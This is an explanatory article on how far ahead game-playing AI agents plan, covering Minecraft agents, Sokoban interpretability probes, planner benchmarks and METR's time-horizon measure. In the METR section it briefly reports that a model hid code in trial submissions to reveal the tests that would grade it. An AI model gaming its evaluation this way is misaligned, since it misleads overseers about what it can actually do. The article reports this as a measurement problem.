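For comparison, Dagan and colleagues wrote a planner that searches over recipes rather than individual moves, so it can miss a shorter sequence and is not strictly optimal. It solves every solvable task in the set because they left out tasks that it couldn't solve within 30 steps.

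| What Llama 70B could do | Easy | Medium | Hard | All solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move and smelt | 38% | 12% | 0% | 18% |
| Also write down its reasoning | 45% | 30% | 2% | 26% |
| Also look up exact recipes | 91% | 83% | 31% | 67% |

Looking up recipes helped the model far more than extra reasoning did, so missing knowledge caused much of its difficulty. But even with the recipes, it failed more than two thirds of the hard tasks. When it succeeded with recipes, it took about four more moves than the planner on average.

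About a sixth of the tasks in *Plancraft* are impossible because a key ingredient is missing. When models could declare a task impossible, a smaller Llama model often did so for tasks it could have solved, and its success rate fell from 22% to 12%. Recognising that a task is impossible requires checking every route to the target, which is closer to real search than following a known recipe is.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used *Plancraft* with newer models to test whether teams of agents do better than a single agent. With the same total computing budget, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse. On a financial analysis task that divides easily into parts, the best team did 81% better than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the worse results to communication, which leaves each agent less room to reason. Teams also have less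 to gain when the longest chain in the graph contains nearly all the steps, as it does for the diamond, because agents can work on few steps at the same time, although they can still split up to look for ore.

The language models in DEPS, XENON and the original *Plancraft* tests are weak by current standards. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested older and newer models on 360 new problems of the kinds used in planning competitions. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced every meaningful name.

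A long plan can be a simple routine repeated many times, and this is more true of elevator problems than of Sokoban. One of GPT-5's plans, for a problem about elevators picking up and delivering passengers, had 1,729 steps, but Lipovetzky and Geffner found that every single-passenger goal in this type of problem needed only k = 2. In Sokoban, where a bad push can be impossible to undo, no model or planner solved even half of the 45 problems.

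### Minecraft tasks that defeat planners

Minecraft tasks aren't always this easy to plan. *MinePlanner* (Hill, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 45 tasks for conventional planning programs, from walking to a given spot to building a log cabin. Each of the 15 types of task has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The world is flat, the agent moves one block at a time, and it needs no tools to break blocks. Two standard planners had two hours per task and 250 gigabytes of memory.

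Together they solved nine of the 45 tasks. They solved none of the hard versions and none of the building tasks, including an easy one that requires placing five blocks in a cross.

Fast Downward, one of the two planners, usually ran out of memory while translating the problem into its internal format. When the translation worked, the search took less than eight seconds. The hard versions contain hundreds or thousands of objects, most of them irrelevant, and both planners failed even at walking to a given spot among about 1,000 of them. A person can easily walk there by ignoring almost all the objects, so the planners' failure at this task is weak evidence of how much lookahead it requires.

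The other planner, ENHSP-20, could process most of the easy and medium tasks but then searched for two hours without finding a plan. This failure looks more like a planning problem. The cabin's goal has 186 conditions that must all hold at the end, while the diamond's has only one. A block needs another block beneath it, and if the agent builds a wall too early, the wall can stop it from reaching the next spot. As with the towers of blocks, the joint goal makes the order matter. People build cabins without exhaustive search, so a good building routine may remove most of the difficulty once someone has found it.

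### Do coarse names make any task look short?

A sceptic could say that all these subgoal counts depend on how broadly the steps are named, since any long task looks short if its steps are broad enough. Chess, for example, has three steps: play the opening, play the middlegame and win the endgame. Similarly, "mine a diamond" covers more than 10,000 actions of digging, finding a way through caves, fighting and avoiding lava. A list of twelve items leaves out all the choices a player makes throughout the task.

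The objection is right about the amount of work. The gap between DEPS's 50% success rate in the text world and its 0.59% in the game comes mostly from what the subgoal names leave out. A count of twelve subgoals does not mean that what VPT or Dreamer 4 did was easy.

It is less convincing about planning, because some ways of dividing a task are better than others. If a stranger takes over a chess game between steps, they inherit a pawn structure that may already have decided the endgame, so the first player should have been thinking about the endgame all along. In Minecraft, a stranger who inherits an iron pickaxe can look for diamonds about as well as the player who made it, and loses only that player's knowledge of which caves are empty. Dreamer 4 worked in much the same way, with separate tasks in a fixed order, and it still reached a diamond in some attempts.

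The planning depth of one applies only to the recipe and doesn't cover the choices a player makes within each step. Many of these concern the next few seconds, such as whether to step around lava or where to place a block to climb out of a hole. Others reach further, like Baker and colleagues' example of picking up the crafting table before digging down. The search for diamonds is the longest step, but a player who can't see through stone has little information to plan with. A simple routine, such as digging down to the right depth and then tunnelling in a straight line, takes more patience than foresight. Getting through a large cave system may take more foresight, but nobody seems to have measured how far ahead the Minecraft agents look when they do it.

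A task's width depends on which facts and actions its description contains, though not on what anyone calls the steps. If "obtain iron ore" is a single action, exploring caves is no longer part of the problem. Bonet and Geffner also show that splitting a problem into subgoals can remove the search entirely. In their terms, a complete policy is a way of splitting a problem into subproblems of width zero, each of which takes at most one action. A fine enough split therefore makes every solvable task trivial to plan, including the cabin and the chess game.

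So part of the difficulty of planning a task is finding how to split it. Splitting the diamond task means looking up what each item requires and tracing those requirements back to the log, while splitting the cabin task means finding an order for 186 blocks in which no block gets in the way of the next.

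## What the agent remembers and who supplies the order of steps

Even after someone has split the diamond task into items, something has to keep track of which item comes next throughout a 20-minute run. VPT chooses each action using the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and Dreamer 4 uses 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. Both are less than 1% of the run. DreamerV3 has no fixed limit because its world model updates a running summary at every step, but details can still fade from the summary. Language-model agents can also keep written notes.

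Frames that have left VPT's 128-frame window can still slightly affect its choices. The network stores some of its calculations on earlier frames, and these can carry traces of even older ones. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, tested this by swapping one early frame for a picture of the inventory screen. The swap still changed the probabilities of VPT's actions after the frame had left the window, but only by about 0.1%.

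### How a few seconds of memory can be enough

Minecraft stores most of what an agent needs to know about its progress. The game keeps the player's items and shows some of them in the hotbar, a row of nine slots at the bottom of the screen. Baker and colleagues left the hotbar visible to VPT and shrank the picture to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which they could still make out the game's menus.

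Suppose an agent is standing in a tunnel and has no record of the last five minutes. Its hotbar shows a stone pickaxe and some cobblestone, but no iron. Unless the agent found the pickaxe in a chest, it must already have collected wood, made a crafting table and mined stone. It has no iron pickaxe, so it should look for iron ore. When ore appears in the hotbar, it should smelt it, and when there are three ingots, it should make the iron pickaxe. A policy can follow these rules without remembering the first tree or representing the diamond.

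The recipe needs very little memory. If we count an item as done once the agent has obtained it, the requirements between the twelve items allow only 16 stages, from an empty inventory to a diamond. Four yes-or-no facts are enough to tell them apart. The rules still work after a death, because an agent with an empty inventory goes back to the trees.

The inventory doesn't show where the agent left its crafting table, which caves it has already searched, or which way it was heading a minute ago. An agent with six seconds of memory loses most of this information unless something on the screen reveals it. The loss probably matters most in the search for diamonds, where a person would try to avoid searching the same place twice.

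Dreamer 4 practices inside a world model, without the game software to keep track of the inventory. The model has to redraw the inventory from its 9.6 seconds of context. When Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside the model, the player completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a small wall. But the items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, which never happens in the real game.

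### Which past frames VPT uses

Jucys and colleagues studied how VPT uses its 6.4-second window of frames. The network has 64 components called attention heads, each of which assigns every frame in the window a weight that sets how much the frame contributes to that head's output. Over the first 1,000 frames of an episode, the heads always gave weight to the last three or four frames. They also repeatedly gave weight to certain older frames until those frames left the window.

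Some of these key-frames showed a block that had just broken or the message that appears when a player makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues speculate that VPT uses the recent frames to track what it is doing and the key-frames to track which part of the task it has reached. However, a high weight doesn't prove that a frame affected the agent's choice, and they studied only one trained version of the network.

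Their other experiments changed what VPT could remember or what it was carrying:

- **No memory.** When VPT could see only the current frame, it barely managed to chop one log and couldn't craft anything. The screen may show which item comes next, but VPT needs recent frames to carry out the step.
- **A blank stretch.** They replaced 128 frames with plain red, which filled the whole window. When the picture returned, VPT was again almost certain to attack the tree in front of it within a few frames. Its choice of where to look took much longer to recover.
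- **Free logs.** They gave VPT enough logs for a crafting table at the start. In most of several hundred episodes it crafted with them and carried on with the task. On rare occasions it opened the inventory, dropped the logs and went off to chop trees.
- **A free iron pickaxe.** They put VPT in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. It chose the tree in one run and the ore in another, although a diamond had earned about 20 times as much reward in training.

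The runs with free logs show that VPT can usually join the recipe partway through, using what it has. The last experiment had only two runs, but it suggests that VPT also has a habit of starting with trees. Jucys and colleagues found another sign of this habit when they placed a stationary villager in brown clothes under some leaves, where a tree trunk would normally be. VPT punched the villager to death in about 30% of episodes. In one run it then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, although it had collected nothing.

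### Dreamer 4's 25 prompts

Dreamer 4 doesn't have to work out the next step from the screen, because the task name it receives as an input acts as a prompt. Hafner and colleagues wrote a fixed sequence of 25 prompts for the diamond test, each with a target count:

| Order | Prompt | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mine_log | 10 |
| 2 | craft_planks | 20 |
| 3 | craft_crafting_table | 1 |
| 4 | place_crafting_table | 1 |
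| 5 | craft_stick | 4 |
| 6 | craft_wooden_pickaxe | 1 |
| 7 | use_wooden_pickaxe | 1 |
| 8 | mine_cobblestone | 3 |
| 9 | craft_planks | 4 |
| 10 | craft_crafting_table | 1 |
| 11 | place_crafting_table | 1 |
| 12 | craft_stick | 4 |
| 13 | craft_stone_pickaxe | 1 |
| 14 | use_stone_pickaxe | 1 |
| 15 | mine_iron_ore | 3 |
| 16 | mine_cobblestone | 8 |
| 17 | craft_planks | 4 |
| 18 | craft_crafting_table | 1 |
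| 19 | place_crafting_table | 1 |
| 20 | craft_furnace | 1 |
| 21 | craft_iron_ingot | 3 |
| 22 | craft_stick | 2 |
| 23 | craft_iron_pickaxe | 1 |
| 24 | use_iron_pickaxe | 1 |
| 25 | mine_diamond | no limit |

The list includes planning that the recipe doesn't. A wooden pickaxe and its crafting table take three logs, but the first prompt is to get ten. Ten logs make 40 planks, and the three crafting tables, the sticks and the wooden pickaxe use about 21 of them. The agent therefore has wood left over for fuel and shouldn't need to return to the surface for more. The list also has the agent make a new crafting table for each pickaxe, so it never has to decide whether to pick up the old one before digging.

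The counts imply that a program outside the agent checks when each step is complete and then changes the prompt. If so, the program keeps track of which step the agent is on for the whole hour, and the agent has to remember only what it is doing within that step. Hafner and colleagues call the sequence linear. If that means the program never returns to an earlier step, an agent that died after making a stone pickaxe would still receive the prompt for iron ore while standing on the surface with no tools.

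Some steps still take several unprompted actions. For instance, when prompted for iron ingots, the agent has to place and open the furnace, though no prompt mentions either action. The final prompt covers the whole search for a diamond.

### Results with and without prompts

Hafner and colleagues also used behavioural cloning to train agents without task prompts or reinforcement learning. Some learned to copy the contractors from scratch, while others started from a network already trained as a world model. Each figure is the share of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which the agent got the item.

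| Item | Cloning, no prompts | Cloning, prompts | World model and cloning, no prompts | World model and cloning, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 71.4% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 99.6% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 33.8% | 86.5% | 77.3% | 97.3% |
| Stone pickaxe | 8.8% | 53.8% | 38.4% | 89.4% |
| Iron ore | 3.6% | 26.5% | 22.0% | 62.9% |
| Furnace | 4.0% | 16.2% | 28.0% | 51.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 27.8% |
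| Iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With world-model training, prompts raised the success rate for the stone pickaxe from 38.4% to 89.4%, and for the iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9%. They helped much more with knowing when to smelt than with finding ore. Dividing an item's success rate by an earlier item's gives a rough estimate of how often the agent got from one to the other. From stone pickaxe to iron ore, the rate was about 57% without prompts and 70% with them. From iron ore to ingot, it was about 5% without prompts and 44% with them.

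The list also affected the furnace figures. Without prompts, the agent with world-model training made a furnace more often than it found iron ore. With prompts, it found ore more often than it made a furnace, because the list puts ore first, although the recipe allows either order.

These results show that the cloned agents depended heavily on the prompts, but they don't show that the order of steps made the difference, because a prompt also specifies the goal. The contractors' recordings include free play and house building, so without a prompt, nothing tells a network trained to copy them that the goal of this episode is diamonds. Lacking a goal seems to slow the agent from the start. Getting a log is the first step and doesn't require knowing any order, yet the agent with world-model training took an average of 5.4 minutes to get its first log without prompts and 1.2 minutes with them.

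The prompts changed training as well as play. An agent that is told which task a recording shows can more easily predict the player's next action, so it may learn each skill better. To separate the effects on training and play, researchers could give an agent one constant prompt, such as "get a diamond", or let it choose its own prompts from the same 20 tasks. Hafner and colleagues list automatic goal discovery as future work.

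The comparison also doesn't include reinforcement learning. The full Dreamer 4 agent always had the prompts, so its results don't show whether reinforcement learning could have taught it the order of steps. Hafner and colleagues also compare it with an offline version of VPT, which never made a wooden pickaxe, but part of that gap comes from the prompts. Their unprompted cloning agent, which made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of episodes, is the fairer comparison with VPT.

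### How VPT managed without prompts

VPT shows that an agent can learn the order of steps. Baker and colleagues note that their main models respond only to past frames, so users can't direct them to a particular task. After reinforcement learning with milestone rewards, VPT still made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute episodes, without a program that specified the next step.

People supplied the order of steps in both cases. Baker and colleagues put it into the rewards, and after roughly 200,000 hours of play the policy no longer needed a list of steps, whereas Dreamer 4 must be given one every time it plays.

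| Agent | Memory during play | Help with the order in training | Help with the order during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.4 seconds | Human videos and milestone rewards | None beyond what the screen shows |
| DreamerV3 | A running summary | Milestone rewards | A count of its inventory |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | Human recordings and a reward for each task | 25 prompts with target counts |

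VPT's success shows that its policy contains the order of steps in some form, but that form could be a set of habits, each triggered by what is on the screen. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the policy does more than that.

### How to detect a plan inside a network

The clearest tests so far come from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, played by the DRC, a small recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The DRC learns by reinforcement learning and has no separate world model, yet it solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before moving. That looks like planning, but good habits might produce the same behaviour.

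Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their results, and lets them guide what it does. They looked for evidence in three steps:

1. **Read the plan.** They trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on the network's internal activity at each square. It had to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probe did far better than one that saw only the board, so the network had worked out much of this information itself.
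2. **Watch the plan form.** The predicted routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network dropped a blocked route and built a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the probe's predictions became more accurate.
3. **Change the plan.** They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the network's activity so that it represented the long route instead.

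Depending on the layer, the edits made the agent switch to the longer walking route in 90% to 99% of cases and push a box along the longer route in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of cases for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing a box.

The third step matters because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to predict the boxes' movements and another to predict the agent's own. The box probe was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead, and edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. The agent probe also predicted fairly well, but edits based on it worked in only 7% of cases.

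Planning doesn't necessarily involve comparing alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the DRC held several plans at once and chose the best, though they had low confidence in this negative result. A more detailed study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that the network can hold two competing routes. Parts of the network directly store the future paths of the agent and the boxes. Erasing what these parts had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by about 58%, compared with about 11% for the remaining parts. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between them, both stayed active.

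These levels had a limit of 120 steps, which would take six seconds in Minecraft. Even so, the Sokoban network has given much stronger evidence of planning than any agent has given by completing a run of 24,000 actions.

### Could the same tests work in Minecraft?

No comparable test seems to have been published for a Minecraft agent. Jucys and colleagues came closest when they edited VPT's internal activity. For example, they made VPT punch empty air by adding the activity that a tree produces and subtracting the activity that an empty field produces. When they reversed the signs, VPT ignored a tree right in front of it. These edits changed what the agent did at that moment, whereas the Sokoban edits changed a route the agent had yet to take.

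Dreamer 4's world model doesn't settle the question either. In the real game, the policy chooses each action without first generating possible futures. During cloning, it is explicitly trained to predict its own actions only up to eight steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds. It could still have learned to represent more distant steps, as the DRC did without being explicitly trained to.

A Minecraft test would do better to probe for a choice that can't be inferred from the screen, such as whether an agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe will take its crafting table along. A probe that predicts "iron ore comes next" would prove little, because anyone can infer that from a stone pickaxe in the hotbar. If a probe could predict whether the agent will take the table well before it acted, and editing the network's activity reversed the choice, that would be evidence of a plan that reaches beyond the next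 reward.

Such an experiment would be harder in Minecraft than in Sokoban. The DRC's internal layout matches the squares of the board, so researchers know where to look for a route, while VPT has no such map of the landscape. VPT also picks its actions partly at random. When Jucys and colleagues placed it between two villagers under leaves about 100 times, it went left about as often as right, and in a few runs it ran past both. Each run takes about 15 minutes of processor time, and the team estimates that detecting a change in behaviour could take hundreds or thousands of runs for each edit.

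## Reliability over a long task, and human time as a measure

VPT picks its actions partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. A longer task gives such an agent more chances to fail, which is why people also treat length as a test of reliability. Suppose a task has N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and a single failure ends the attempt. The agent then succeeds with probability

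pᴺ.

With 24,000 steps, tiny differences in p matter enormously.

| Chance of getting each action right | Chance of completing 24,000 actions |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 99.99% | 9% |
| 99.997% | 49% |
| 99.999% | 79% |

By this reasoning, an agent that often finishes a 24,000-action task must be extremely dependable, even if it never plans ahead.

However, p depends on the unit just as N does. For the same agent, completing the task half the time, p is about 99.997% if we count ticks, 99.988% if we count decisions made five times a second, and 94.4% if we count the twelve items.

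The formula also leaves out retries. Suppose a task has twelve steps, and each try at a step succeeds half the time. An agent with one try per step completes all twelve in about one run in 4,000, while an agent with up to five tries per step completes them in 68% of runs. Minecraft usually allows retries, because a wrong turn wastes only a fraction of a second and a player who digs into an empty cave can dig somewhere else. An agent can make thousands of poor choices in a run that succeeds, so we can't work out its error rate per tick from its success rate.

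### Where Dreamer 4's attempts fail

Hafner and colleagues recorded Dreamer 4's success rates over 1,000 episodes, which can be used to test directly whether failures are spread evenly. As before, the ratio of two items' rates is roughly the chance of getting from one to the other. These chances multiply, so their logarithms add, and the last column uses this to divide the whole fall from 100% to 0.7% among the stages.

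| Item | Success rate | Relative to the row above | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe (first seven items) | 90.1% | 90% | 2% |
| Iron ore | 66.7% | 74% | 6% |
| Furnace | 58.1% | 87% | 3% |
| Iron ingot | 39.5% | 68% | 8% |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0% | 73% | 6% |
| Diamond | 0.7% | 2.4% | 75% |

The search for a diamond accounts for three quarters of the fall, and the first seven items for almost none of it. The ratios are approximate because an agent can skip a stage. For example, the offline version of VPT in the same tests got cobblestone in 6.9% of episodes without ever making a pickaxe, by taking it from chests or picking it up after monsters exploded.

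A constant failure rate per frame fits these numbers very badly. Dreamer 4 took 6.7 minutes on average to make a stone pickaxe and 20.7 minutes to find a diamond. If it had kept failing at the rate of the first 6.7 minutes, it would have found a diamond in about 72% of episodes, roughly 100 times as often as it did. A constant rate estimated from the diamond results instead predicts a stone pickaxe in only 20% of episodes.

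Lack of time doesn't explain the failures at the last step either. Episodes lasted an hour, so an agent that made its iron pickaxe after the average 13.3 minutes had about 47 minutes left to search. If the chance of finding a diamond had been small and equal in each of those minutes, the finds would have been spread over the whole period, at an average of around 35 minutes into the episode. The seven finds came much earlier. The sample is small, but it suggests that most searches either succeeded soon or failed in a way the agent couldn't recover from. Death is an obvious candidate for such a failure, because an agent that has lost its pickaxe can't mine a diamond however long it searches.

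The pᴺ argument is more useful for understanding improvement. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes before reinforcement learning, which raised that rate by 72%. No stage in the table up to the iron pickaxe improved by more than about a quarter. Several modest gains multiplied into a large one, as the formula predicts when an agent has to get through every stage.

### VPT and its human players

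Baker and colleagues gave VPT the harder goal of making a diamond pickaxe and compared its success rates within ten minutes with those of their contractors.

| Item | VPT | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues describe the agent as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. That fairly describes the rates, but the conditions differed. VPT had practised under a ten-minute limit, while the contractors, who had 20 minutes, had less reason to hurry and might sensibly have gathered extra wood or food first. Ryu and colleagues read the 15% as the result of the full 20 minutes, which would make VPT's lead more impressive, but Baker and colleagues' caption gives ten minutes.

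About one in four iron pickaxes led to a diamond, for both VPT and the contractors. The two differ more in the last row. 80% of the contractors who got a diamond also made the diamond pickaxe, compared with about one in eight of the VPT episodes that got one. The tool needs two more diamonds, two sticks and a crafting table. The contractors were measured at the same ten-minute mark, so lack of time probably doesn't fully explain the difference. VPT lost a larger share of its remaining runs in this short final stage than in the search for the first diamond.

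The gap between VPT's 20% and Dreamer 4's 0.7% mostly reflects different training conditions, so it doesn't show that the older agent copes better with long tasks. VPT reached its rate in a sixth of the time and without prompts, but it had practised at length in the real game, while Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings. Two very different results also appear under the name VPT, because Hafner and colleagues' comparison uses the version without reinforcement learning.

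### Keyboard-and-mouse agents in 2026

The best 2026 result under Dreamer 4's offline conditions comes from a version of Mirror that learned the controls from recorded human actions. Ryu and colleagues report that it obtained a diamond in 5.5% of 128 hour-long episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. Each rate is based on seven successful episodes, so Mirror's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and Dreamer 4's from 0.3% to 1.4%. Mirror's lead is therefore real, but its size is uncertain.

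| | VPT | Dreamer 4 | Mirror with recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Practice in the real game | About 200,000 hours | None | None |
| Program that supplies the next step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 0.7% | 5.5% |

Ryu and colleagues attribute Mirror's advantage over Dreamer 4 to the division of labour between a video planner and an action model, but other differences may have helped as much. Mirror's planner started from a 14-billion-parameter video model, whereas Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters in all. The program that chose Mirror's next step also checked the inventory and worked backwards from the diamond to the first missing item, rather than following a fixed list. An agent that died and lost everything therefore went back to collecting wood. If many of Dreamer 4's searches failed because it died, this ability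 to start again could alone explain much of the gap.

The video planner could not manage the whole task without that program. On its own, it handled Minecraft tasks of three to five minutes, but Ryu and colleagues say it still cannot handle tasks that take an hour.

Pan-4B, from the startup Pantograph, is a more general keyboard-and-mouse agent. It trained on about 500,000 hours of internet video and then on 2,000 hours of recorded human actions. It is goal-conditioned, meaning the user gives it a goal when it plays instead of designing a reward for each task beforehand. Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, says Pan learned to fight monsters, build walls and explore in search of goals shown as pictures. He finds the method's generality more interesting than how well the agent plays, and concedes that the agent is much less consistent than the hand-programmed characters in ordinary games. Ryu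 and colleagues discuss Pan-4B as related work but leave it out of their diamond comparison.

### METR's time horizon

Success rates also underlie the best-known attempt to measure tasks in human time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

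1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An 80% horizon works the same way.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long GPT-5 works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

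Recent models are now largely beyond the range that the scale can measure. When METR (2026) released its current set of tasks in January, it noted that the newest models already failed relatively few of them. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR began to warn that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differed greatly depending on whether it counted runs with cheating as successes or failures. For instance, the model had hidden code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it.

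*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

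### Twenty minutes of Minecraft on METR's scale

The diamond task's 20 minutes are short on a scale that runs to 16 hours, but they may not be comparable to 20 minutes of a software task. Most of the time in a software task goes on reading, thinking and trying things out, so a longer task usually contains more problems to solve. A Minecraft player spends much of the time walking and digging at speeds that the game fixes. If the game let players move and dig twice as fast, the task would take perhaps half as long but require the same decisions. These fixed speeds also limit programs, which can write code faster than a person but can't walk through Minecraft faster than the game allows.

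METR also counts work that different people could do in parallel as many short tasks rather than one long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same goes for searching an enormous text for a few hidden facts. Looking for diamonds resembles that search, since ten players with iron pickaxes could explore ten caves at once. Getting the iron pickaxe is harder to divide, but more than half of the contractors did it within ten minutes. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts, and the diamond task involves little work of this kind.

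Some considerations point the other way. METR's professionals know their field but are new to the particular task, whereas the 20-minute figure is for players who already know the recipes and where to find diamonds. Someone who had to work these out would need much longer. METR also averages only the times of successful attempts. With a 20-minute limit, that method would put the human time for a diamond pickaxe below 20 minutes, even though the contractors' median attempt took longer.

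If we apply METR's 50% threshold to the ladder anyway, Dreamer 4 passes it at the furnace and falls below it at the iron ingot. VPT passes it at the iron pickaxe, which took the median contractor a little under ten minutes. So neither agent has a 20-minute horizon even on the task it trained for, and other Minecraft tasks would give different answers. In one test that Ryu and colleagues report, the agent has to build an animal pen, which takes a person a few minutes. People succeeded 95% of the time, but every learning-based agent, including one derived from VPT, failed in all the test worlds. Human time is a poor guide to which of these tasks will be hard for an agent, because the difficulty depends so much on what the agent practised.

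### A constant rate of failure

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success on a task of human length t is then

2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the pᴺ argument with minutes in place of steps. It implies that an agent can do tasks of about a third of its half-life with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about a seventieth with 99%. For GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, that would be 44 minutes and 2 minutes.

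Ord found that the formula fitted METR's data well and took this as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the task. He left open whether it would hold for other kinds of task. METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results gives some reason for caution even on METR's own tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same risk of failure, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results. The smooth average seems to come partly from combining tasks the model can do with tasks it can't.

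Dreamer 4 has no single half-life either. It made a stone pickaxe in 90.1% of episodes, and the contractors' median time for stone tools was 2.3 minutes, which gives a half-life of about 15 minutes. It obtained a diamond, a 20-minute task, in 0.7% of episodes, which gives a half-life of less than three minutes.

Where the model does fit, making a task longer lowers the success rate even if the task needs little planning, just because the agent has more chances to fail. An agent with excellent foresight could fail such a task through an occasional slip, and one with no foresight could complete it if it slipped rarely enough. We couldn't infer from either result how far ahead the agent looks.

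### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this directly on language models in 2025. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Because the model had all the knowledge it needed and an explicit plan, the task tested only whether it could keep carrying out the same easy step.

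Many models that were almost perfect on a single step still made errors when a task had enough steps. Larger models completed many more steps than smaller ones, even when both could do a single step reliably. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement too small to notice on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

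However, the steps were not independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the earlier turns, the model made more in the later ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

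These experiments show that a model can fail a long task that requires no planning, and can get much better at long tasks without getting better at planning. The Minecraft results allow a looser version of the same test. Dreamer 4's prompts told it what to make next, so it didn't have to work out the recipe, yet it turned an ingot into an iron pickaxe only about 73% of the time. The last prompt leaves the whole search to the agent, so failures there could come from careless execution, poor exploration or a lack of foresight, and we can't tell which from the success rate.

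Remembering failed attempts can sometimes help an agent. Ryu and colleagues had Mirror try to escape from a lake of lava, returning it to the start each time it fell in. When they erased its record of earlier attempts after every death, it escaped 3% of the time. When it kept the record, it began to favour particular directions and escaped more often. A cloned VPT agent gained no comparable benefit from keeping its memory.

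## The 2026 Ender Dragon attempts counted by each measure

For experienced players, the diamond is an early goal. In Scientific American, Jeff Clune, one of VPT's developers, named killing the Ender Dragon as an even bigger target for AI. The dragon lives in the End, a separate dimension. To get there, a player has to collect materials in another dimension, the Nether, make Eyes of Ender from them, and use these to find and open a portal in an underground stronghold.

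Two AI attempts to kill the Ender Dragon drew attention in autumn 2026, and one succeeded. Its researchers published enough figures to measure the length of a single run in nearly every unit that people have used for Minecraft tasks.

### How the four agents played

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* describes the successful run, in which four agents each controlled one player in the same newly generated world. Their only instruction about the game was to defeat the dragon by any means survival mode allows and to share the work as they saw fit.

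The agents played by writing short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft players, and reading the text that came back, such as the player's position and inventory or an error message. They didn't see the screen or press keys. One program might send the player to a certain spot to mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. A plugin computed walking routes around obstacles.

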